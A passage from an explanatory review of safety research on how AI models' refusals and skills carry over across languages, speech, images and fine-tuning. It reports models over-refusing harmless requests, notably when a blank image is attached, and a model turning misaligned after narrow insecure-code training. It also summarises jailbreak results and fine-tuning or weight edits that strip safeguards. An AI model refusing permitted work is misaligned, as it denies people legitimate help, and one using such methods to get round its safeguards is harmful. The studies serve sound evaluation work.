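| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |

Three models account for the whole average gap, and the other ten have an average gap of about zero. Two of the three are small models from 2024, but the third, Mistral Large 3, is a larger, newer model. Lee and colleagues write that the gap was within 1 point for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their own results show a larger gap for Gemini 3 Pro.

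On these requests, the gap has narrowed a great deal since 2023. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 6.6 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and GPT-5.2 shows no such difference. However, Deng's requests have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them. A small gap also doesn't make a model safe. The average unsafe rate of 22.2% in high-resource languages is far above the 3.6% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-4. The two studies used different judges, which may explain much of the increase.

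In the other study, Zhang and colleagues used the same requests and collected ten answers to each from 61 configurations of closed models. English was the least safe language for 22 of them, though 16 of the 22 are versions of Grok and many configurations differ only in how much randomness the settings allow. The result for Grok is still clear, since it gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models, which in this study included small ones such as GPT-4o mini, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

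A model could look safer in Bengali because it failed to understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok's answers and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of them. Correcting for these changed the unsafe rate by less than 1 percentage point. They have no explanation for why some models are less safe in English, but they found the same pattern with a second set of requests.

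In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested 14 models on jailbreak prompts in English and Korean, and the average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean. Testers had refined many of these prompts in English against American models, so translation may have made them less effective. When Lee and colleagues asked directly, without jailbreaks, the five open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often in Korean than in English, while the closed models complied 4.5 points less often. Models also refused more of the harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many, so some of their caution was over-refusal.

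Lee and colleagues also replaced American people, places and institutions in some requests with Korean equivalents. This lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, so a local setting did not weaken refusals for these models. They note that results were the opposite on two other Korean benchmarks, which contain new harmful requests written around local topics.

The institutes' exercise tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Both were usually a little less safe outside English, but results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English result. In Cantonese, unacceptable answers were about as common as in English. On requests involving privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

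Neither of the May 2026 studies included Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, the languages in which GPT-4's refusals had dropped the most. The low-resource languages that Lee and colleagues retested have many speakers, and Deng and colleagues put the number of native Bengali speakers at 285 million. The gap in refusals may not have narrowed for languages with far less text.

Filters also work less well in some languages than in others. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the developers of two recent filters report that the filters cover 17 and 119 languages, but independent tests of filters have been less encouraging. One test of hate-speech detection in Southeast Asian languages found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog. A simple fix is to translate the text into English before filtering it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which this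 worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

### Comparing lost skill with lost refusals

Most of these studies measure only safety, so they cannot show whether skills carry over to other languages better than refusals do. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) measured both on the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It used 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, a benchmark that also contains harmless lookalikes, and 100 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The table gives the results for English and six of the eleven other languages tested.

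| Language | Llama, unsafe requests refused | Llama, maths solved | Qwen, unsafe requests refused | Qwen, maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.5% | 44.0% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 93.7% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Chinese | 91.2% | 36.4% | 80.8% | 70.7% |
| Polish | 84.4% | 39.0% | 80.7% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 86.4% | 31.0% | 83.9% | 62.0% |
| Persian | 84.8% | 32.0% | 76.6% | 62.0% |
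| Turkish | 69.5% | 28.3% | 75.1% | 58.6% |

Maths scores fell further than refusals, relative to English, in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In Turkish, Llama's refusals fell by 29% and its maths score by 36%, while Qwen's refusals fell by 8% and its maths score by 21%. For these two models, the claim that capabilities carry over better than safety is wrong, at least if maths is the capability.

Counting failures gives a different comparison. The share of unsafe requests that Llama did not refuse rose twelvefold, from 2.5% in English to 30.5% in Turkish, while its maths error rate rose only from 56% to 72%. This comparison matters more to someone worried about harmful output, but the twelvefold increase is partly due to the low rate in English. The maths samples are also small, and the drops in maths scores in Russian, Chinese and Polish could be due to chance.

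Competition maths may be a harsher test of skill than most harmful requests, but the harmful answers also got worse outside English. When the models went along with jailbreak prompts, their answers scored 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English, while in the other languages Llama averaged 51 and Qwen 55. Al Sahili and colleagues think the models followed the long role-play prompts less competently in those languages, although a length limit also cut off more of the non-English answers.

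Qwen refused harmful requests at a steady rate across languages, but outside English it was worse at telling them from harmless ones. It refused 6.4% of the harmless lookalikes in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in every other language. Llama's problem was mainly that it refused too few harmful requests, and a single safety score would have hidden this difference between the models.

Both models are small, and larger ones may lose less of either. Zhang and colleagues found that 0.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers in Javanese, and none in the other languages, showed that it had failed to understand the request. In 2023, 30% to 67% of GPT-4's answers in Zulu, Hmong and Guarani were unclear. The languages differ, and understanding a request takes less skill than solving a maths problem, but the comparison suggests that confusion rarely keeps newer models from giving harmful answers in these languages.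 Misunderstanding does not explain all the failures to refuse either. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models can answer a harmful request even when their internal activations still mark it as harmful. Some training methods also improve safety in languages that the training did not include.

A model's weak skills in a language can themselves be dangerous. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Better refusals would do little to prevent this, because asking whether a product is safe is a reasonable request.

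## The same harmful request in text, speech and images

A translated request is still text, but speech and images change the medium. Refusals learned in text carry over to speech very well when the words convey the harm, but less reliably when a voice or picture does. Attaching an image can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Harmful requests in speech

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o avoided unsafe output almost as well in speech as in text, an early example of refusals carrying over. OpenAI had trained one network on text, images and sound together, and concluded that its refusal training for text also worked for spoken answers.

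The text filter that OpenAI runs on transcripts blocks spoken output in certain high-severity categories. It also blocks requests for erotic and violent speech, which OpenAI thought might be more evocative than the same words in writing.

Some spoken requests have no counterpart in text, and OpenAI had to train new behaviour for these. An early version of GPT-4o refused to identify people by their voices in 83% of the cases where it should have refused, and the released version did so in 98%. OpenAI also had to train the model to refuse questions about a speaker's intelligence but give hedged answers about their accent. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 60% to 84%.

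The synthetic voices in these tests limit what the results can show. OpenAI tried 27 English voices from speakers in many countries and found no difference in the model's refusals, but it cautioned that its tests did not cover intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. It left out or rewrote text that is awkward to read aloud, such as equations and code, and it scored a transcript of each answer, which would miss anything harmful in the sound.

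*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test in English and Chinese. Part of it presents the same items as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. The table shows English results for text and clean speech. The last two columns show how often a model repeated a credential, such as a password or an account number, that it was supposed to withhold.

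| Model | Harmful requests refused, text | Harmful requests refused, speech | Credentials leaked, text | Credentials leaked, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 69.9% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 66.8% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 19.4% | 81.1% |

Speech changed the refusal rate by at most 1 point in the three open-weight models and raised it in both Gemini models. In English, varying the voices and background sounds changed it by less than 1 point.

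Privacy protection carried over less well, but the large losses were all in the Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro withheld most credentials in text but leaked most of them in speech. The open-weight models leaked most credentials on both surfaces, so they had little protection to lose. The pattern was similar for private matters such as health and relationships. Across both languages, Gemini 3 Pro's leak rate rose from 8% in text to 37% in clean speech, while Kimi-Audio's fell from 25% to 14%.

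How much harm the leaks would do is debatable, because in these tests the user supplies the credential and asks the model to repeat, format, check or save it, and any repetition counts as a leak. Someone who asks a voice assistant to read back an account number may have a good reason. But Gemini 3 Pro withheld most of the same credentials in text, so whatever rule it had learned did not carry over to speech. When asked, Gemini 3 Flash identified the credentials as sensitive 98% of the time in English speech, so a failure to recognize them doesn't explain its leaks.

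Both Gemini models were also less fair in speech than in text. When asked to choose between two people who differed only in a label such as gender or race, they stayed neutral 4 to 25 points less often in speech.

Jailbreaks weakened refusals in both text and speech, usually more in text. Under single-message jailbreaks in English, Gemini 3 Flash refused 17% of requests in text and 48% in speech. Kimi-Audio was the exception, refusing 78% in text and 63% in speech. Wang and colleagues suggest that models lean more toward helpfulness in text and give longer answers, while in speech they more often give short refusals. Jailbreaks written for text may also lose some of their effect when a synthetic voice reads them out.

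### Risks that only the voice reveals

A transcript leaves out who is speaking, how they sound and who else is in the room. In the other part of their benchmark, Wang and colleagues used harmlessly worded requests, so any reason for caution came from the sound. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. A system prompt reminded the models that the voice and background might matter.

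When asked directly, Gemini 3 Pro identified a child's voice 83% of the time, but it adjusted its answer to the child in only 40% of the tests. When the researchers instead wrote in the prompt that the speaker was a child, it adjusted its answer in 85%. Qwen3-Omni identified the child's voice 90% of the time but adjusted its answer in 0.5% of the tests, and GPT-4o's audio model never adjusted its answer. These models could often detect the child, and Gemini 3 Pro usually responded well to the same information in writing, so most of Gemini 3 Pro's failures come from not using what it detected.

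For angry speakers, by contrast, writing out the emotion raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of suitable answers only from 16% to 32%. The model seems not to have learned the expected response, which was to calm the speaker down before explaining how to use a sharp knife. This gap in training would also show up in text.

Synthetic speech is a possible weakness here too, so three adults recorded some of the scripts. Average scores changed by at most 3.2 points, but the recordings did not include child speakers or slurred speech.

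Wang and colleagues also played an unsafe request underneath a harmless one. Between 5% and 15% of the responses were unsafe, depending on the model and language. In roughly half or more of those cases, the same model handled the unsafe request safely when it came alone.

A filter that checks transcripts, like OpenAI's, cannot catch a risk that is evident only from the speaker's voice. It would allow the question about the power drill whether an adult or a child asked it.

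### How an attached image changes refusals

Putting a harmful request in visual form can make a model considerably less likely to refuse it. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a harmful answer in at least one of five tries for 40.9% of requests in visual form, compared with 10.7% in an equivalent textual form.

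Images can also make a model more cautious, even when they contain nothing. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added the same blank white image to 100 neutral requests, 100 borderline requests (which sounded harmful but were not) and 100 harmful requests, leaving the text unchanged. The table shows the results for four commercial models, without the image and then with it.

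| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests that got harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The first three models gave fewer harmful answers with images, although GPT-4o mini's improvement could be due to chance. Their refusal rates on borderline requests also rose by 23 to 51 points, so much of the apparent safety is over-refusal. A test with only harmful requests would not detect this over-refusal, and the models would simply look safer with images.

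Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad a harmful answer is. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the break-even point:

**k = ((1 − p) / p) × (rise in wrongful refusals / fall in harmful answers)**

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, and k is how many times worse a harmful answer has to be than a wrongful refusal for the caution to be worthwhile. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second fraction is 51/18, or 2.8. If one in ten requests were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be about 25 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Help with a weapon may be that much worse, but a rude joke probably isn't.

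The caution could be sensible if people attach images more often to risky requests, but Zhang and colleagues could not measure whether they do. The models' refusals also varied with details unrelated to risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline requests was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the increase in refusals by only 6 to 12 points in the three affected models. A blank image hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate, but the rate rose from 14% to 39% when a system message mentioned an attached image and there was none.

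The effect was very different in some open-weight models. Qwen3-VL 8B's refusal rate on the borderline requests was about 30 percentage points higher with a blank image. The researchers ran this model themselves without a filter, so the extra refusals come from its weights. Three other open-weight models showed no clear increase in refusals. In one of these, Pixtral 12B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 48% to 81%. The study tested only blank images and simple drawn ones, so photographs might have a different effect.

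### Harmful pictures and harmful text inside pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, varied the image and the text separately to find out whether models respond to what an image shows. They combined each of 472 harmful purposes with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful picture and an image of the harmful request in writing. They tested ten open-weight models and also looked inside them for the parts that produce refusals.

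When the text was itself a harmful request, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time regardless of the image. Changing the image usually made little difference, with exceptions in both directions. Qwen2.5-VL 7B refused 91% of the requests without an image and 77% with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL 2B's refusal rate rose from 86% to 96%.

In another condition, the text said only that the image showed an activity and asked for the steps to perform it. All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful text than when it contained a harmful picture. InternVL3.5 8B, for example, refused 89% of requests when the image contained text and 58% when it contained a picture. Li and colleagues conclude that models refuse mainly in response to harmful text, including text they read from an image. This fits the results for speech, where refusals carried over well when the harm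 was in the words and poorly when it was in the voice.

The comparison probably overstates the danger of pictures, because a picture may leave unclear a harmful purpose that text can state exactly. The study counted every answer other than a refusal as compliance, so even a harmless description of what the people in a photograph were doing would count.

Harmful pictures did cause some refusals on their own. The models refused harmless questions 1% to 6% of the time without an image and 4% to 42% of the time with a harmful picture. Most of these refusals were mistakes, because the questions had nothing to do with the pictures.

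### How well skills carry over

Models also perform worse on ordinary tasks when the medium changes. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 1,516 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. Some of the words in each question were replaced with pictures of the same things, such as playing cards or a petrol tank. All 42 models did worse, losing 19.6 points on average. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for the small InternVL2 8B. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

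Unclear pictures may account for part of this loss. In a multiple-choice check, two people identified 92% and 89% of the pictures correctly. The average question had four or five pictures, so a small share of unclear ones could affect many questions. The loss was much smaller when each image showed the missing word in writing. Skills, like refusals, therefore carry over better to text inside images than to pictures. Some of the missing refusals in the test by Li and colleagues may have occurred because models failed to recognize what a picture showed.

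Adding a blank image to a prompt may change how often a model refuses requests without affecting its ability to answer questions. When Hua and colleagues added blank white images to the full text, accuracy stayed within 1 point of the text-only result. In several of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, a blank white image changed refusal rates for borderline requests by tens of points. The two studies did not run this check on the same models, so the comparison only suggests this difference.

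Moving a model from text to speech can weaken its skills much more than its refusals. GPT-4o scored 92% on a set of reasoning questions in text, but its speech version scored 66%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). Its score for avoiding unsafe output fell by only 2 points. Although the versions of GPT-4o differed slightly, and solving a logic puzzle is harder than recognizing a harmful request, refusals clearly carried over better than reasoning in this case.

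*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) counts changes on individual questions, the closest equivalent to conditioned divergence. In one test of 1,000 reasoning questions, a model answered 719 correctly in text but got 178 of those (25%) wrong in speech. It got another 56 right only in speech, so the net loss was 12 points. Refusal rates for the open-weight models in VoxSafeBench changed by no more than 1 point.

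A few kinds of task can account for most of the loss. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), these were puzzles about which of several people are lying. Without them, the gap between text and speech shrank from 13.1 to 3.9 points for Microsoft's Phi-4, and a Qwen model did 1.9 points better in speech than in text. Some of the loss in real conversations may also come from how people word things when they speak. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), rewording written questions in a casual spoken style clearly reduced accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

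Voice models have improved quickly. The best now score above 99% on the questions that GPT-4o struggled with, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Scores that high leave almost no room for a gap between text and speech, so finding one requires harder tests.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 customer-service tasks that require holding a conversation and changing records correctly. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Three voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. On Artificial Analysis's version of the test, three newer voice models score above 70%, but changes to the simulated callers make these scores only loosely comparable with the earlier ones.

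These product comparisons mix the effect of speech with differences between models. GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, while the voice agents had to reply almost at once. The same problem affects an even larger gap in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-5 solved 74.8% of competition maths problems in text and OpenAI's GPT-realtime solved 6.1% by voice. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the medium.

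### Joint training and attached encoders

Developers build multimodal models in two main ways. Some train a model on several kinds of input together from early on. Others take a finished text model and add an encoder, a network that converts images or sound into a form the text model can process. The text model may have had its refusal training before the encoder was added, so one might expect refusals to carry over better with joint training.

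Li and colleagues tested ten models, some of each kind. The table shows how often each refused to list the steps of the activity in an image.

| Model | Design | Harmful picture | Harmful text in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Attached encoder | 62% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Attached encoder | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Attached encoder | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Attached encoder | 89% | 98% |
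| InternVL3.5 8B | Attached encoder | 58% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | Attached encoder | 55% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Joint training | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B Thinking | Joint training | 51% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Joint training | 89% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | Joint training | 10% | 62% |

Joint training did not close the gap between pictures and text. The gap averaged 18 points for the models with attached encoders and 28 points for the jointly trained ones, but there are too few models to conclude that joint training widens it. The two versions of Qwen3.5 9B differ by 42 points on harmful pictures, far more than the two groups differ on average, so a model's reasoning mode may matter more than how its developer added images.

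There is less evidence for speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that process sound directly from pipelines that first transcribe it for a text model. A pipeline should keep the text model's refusals as long as the transcript is accurate. Artificial Analysis found in 2024 that a pipeline built around GPT-4o also lost very little reasoning ability. But a pipeline discards the speaker's tone and apparent age, so it cannot adjust its answer when the speaker sounds like a child.

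Aloufi and colleagues found that refusal rates differed between speech and text in Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4 Multimodal. Both models combine audio with text in the same general way, so the experiment does not compare designs. GPT-4o shows that a jointly trained model can keep its refusals in speech. Testing whether joint training was the reason would require a comparable model with an attached audio encoder and the same refusal training.

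## What customer fine-tuning does to refusals and to skills

A text model usually needs further training, known as fine-tuning, before it can accept images or speech. Businesses also fine-tune finished models on examples of their own work, to get a particular style or better results on a narrow task. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. For closed models, some providers offer a fine-tuning API. The customer uploads example prompts with good answers, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy without receiving its weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

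Moving a model from chat to tools, speech or another language changes its input but not its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a customer can weaken a model-level mitigation such as refusal training without changing anything labelled "safety". The provider can still put filters around the tuned copy, but a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that closed models with a fine-tuning API are much closer to open models in their risks.

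### Harmful, harmless and narrowly bad data

Customers who fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers usually want to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as ordinary questions and answers, can weaken refusals by accident. Training a model in one specific fault, such as writing insecure code, may also make it behave badly on subjects the training data didn't cover.

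In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on harmful and harmless data. They tested the models with 330 requests for things that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on 100 harmful examples, the share of answers scored 5 rose from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama 2. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) that fine-tuning could also remove the safeguards of newer closed models.

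The results for harmless data matter more to ordinary customers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models for a single pass on each of two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-score answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. When the researchers attached an image encoder to Llama 2 and trained it on harmless questions about pictures, the rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. A developer who builds an image model this way may therefore weaken its refusals before any customer gets it.

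Refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in both models, perhaps because the developers' safety training had covered those subjects less well. Fine-tuning with larger adjustments at each step, or with smaller batches of examples, generally weakened refusals more.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how reliable a single result of this kind is. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed. They gave every copy 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and data, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, one copy of Llama complied with 73% of the requests and another, trained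 identically except for the seed, complied with 82%. Repeated tests of the same copy also varied more after fine-tuning than before, so a customer who tests one tuned model once may get a good score by chance.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to versions without instruction tuning. If they tested those versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than from losing refusals.

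Another experiment tested whether the data or the process of fine-tuning does the damage. Llama answered the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself and was then trained on its own answers. Compliance rose far less than it did with the original answers, and after one pass on the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. The process alone therefore does little harm, and the damage depends on how the new answers differ from what the model would have written.

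### What happens to skills in the same training

Fraser and colleagues did not test the tuned models' skills. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both refusals and skills in the same tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models were trained on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either by adjusting all the weights or by using LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers and the score on MMLU, the benchmark of academic knowledge.

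| Training | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, harmful answers | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples that could change all the weights, the models kept much more of their skill than their safety. On MMLU, Llama lost about 31% of its score above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and Qwen lost about 9%. Llama's share of safe answers fell by 74% and Qwen's by 61%.

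With 5,000 examples, this was no longer true. Llama's MMLU score was barely above guessing, so it had lost proportionally more knowledge than safety, and Qwen had lost roughly half of each. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of skills as mild compared with the loss of safety, which fits their results for 100 examples but not for 5,000.

Fine-tuning with LoRA gives the clearest case of a model losing safety while keeping most of its skills. After training on 5,000 examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 44.8% of harmful requests but lost only about 3 points on MMLU. The same training barely reduced Qwen's safety or skills, and training on 100 examples made both models slightly safer. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the model, the method and the amount of data.

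These rates are also far above the 12% to 32% that Qi and colleagues found with much larger harmless datasets. Guo and colleagues made larger adjustments at each step, used smaller batches and went through the data five times when they trained all the weights. Larger adjustments and smaller batches had increased the damage in the earlier study. Qi and colleagues also counted only answers with the worst score.

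Refusals might be easy to lose simply because developers train them last. To test this, Guo and colleagues gave other copies extra training on science questions or news articles, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. But Llama had already scored 92.6% before the extra training, so this was a poor test of whether recently learned skills are easier to lose.

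News recall is a better comparison because the extra training did improve it. Qwen's score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 and then fell to 37.9, losing about a fifth of the gain. By contrast, a copy of Qwen trained on 10,000 extra safety examples went from giving no harmful answers to giving them 67.5% of the time. Llama's news score rose from 44.6 to 46.2 and then fell to 39.8, below where it started. The Qwen result suggests that refusals are unusually fragile even among recently learned behaviours, but the Llama result gives less reason to think so.

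Researchers have found that fine-tuning on other kinds of harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning speech models on harmless data suppressed their refusals but left their ability to detect harm intact.

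A customer is more likely to notice lost skills than lost refusals. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to hold back some of their own data and check that the tuned model does better on it than the original model does. A company that tuned a model to sort invoices would see in this test if the model had become worse at sorting them, but it would have no reason to include harmful requests.

### Whether similar data does more damage

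Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, proposed that fine-tuning weakens refusals most when the customer's data resembles the developer's safety training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers trained their own chat models from the pretrained Llama 2. Each model's safety examples were either the most similar to the customer's data, the least similar or chosen at random, with similarity judged by the model's internal representations of the text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows how often the models trained on 5,000 safety examples gave harmful answers to harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

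| Model and customer data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The models with the least similar safety data were safer in every row, and also in four further comparisons with 1,000 safety examples, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Most of the differences are within the 9-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found between identical runs. The largest difference, 10.3 points in the last row, probably includes a gap from before fine-tuning, when the 13B models averaged 16.7% harmful answers with the most similar safety data and 10.3% with the least similar. The pattern was less regular with harmful customer data, and in one case the least similar safety data gave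 the worst result.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. The 13B model trained on the full set of about 7,800 safety examples had a rate of 53.3% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, compared with 70.0% for the best selection of 5,000.

Skills changed less than safety here as well. In the 7B models with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers from about 7% to 40–45%. A 1-to-10 score for conversation quality fell from about 7 to between 6.0 and 6.9.

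Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep several versions of a model, each trained on different safety data, and fine-tune the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's examples. Given the size of the effect, this would reduce the damage only a little. They also recommend keeping safety data secret, since someone who had it could look for similar data that seems harmless.

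### Dangerous knowledge with and without refusals

A model that stops refusing is only as dangerous as its knowledge allows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the two separately in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons and cyberattacks. For compliance, they used openly harmful requests on the same subjects. They then multiplied the results:

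**effective dangerous capability = (share of knowledge questions answered correctly) × (share of harmful requests complied with)**

The safety gap is how much this product changes when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers removed them by fine-tuning or editing the weights directly.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed the Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Compliance rose from typically below 5% in the original models to as much as 95% in the altered ones. Refusal training had therefore changed which questions the models answered without removing their knowledge.

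The gap grew with model size in both families. Suppose altering two models raises their compliance from 5% to 95%. The score of a model that answers 55% of the knowledge questions correctly would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, while the score of one that answers 85% correctly would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe before the change, as did most of the real models. A developer that tests an open model only with its safeguards in place would therefore miss most of the added risk that comes with size.

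The product is a rough measure. A model with no knowledge of biology could get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can explain a procedure correctly from start to finish. The researchers had another model grade answers to harmless trivia questions, and fine-tuned copies typically scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Fine-tuning therefore caused some loss of skill that the multiple-choice tests had not detected, while editing the weights directly caused almost none.

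Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a developer can instead try to keep it out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. This safeguard resists later fine-tuning because the model never learned the material, so there is no suppressed knowledge to release.

This result is good evidence that model-level mitigations can survive fine-tuning. It also fits the broader pattern, because a missing capability carries over to a tuned copy just as an existing one does. But the method suits only harms that depend on specialized knowledge, which writing a threatening message, for example, does not. Even for harms that do, someone who has the missing material can train the model on it or put it in the prompt.

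### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on narrow bad data can cause faults well outside the area that data covers. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to produce insecure code, and it then misbehaved in response to queries that had nothing to do with code.

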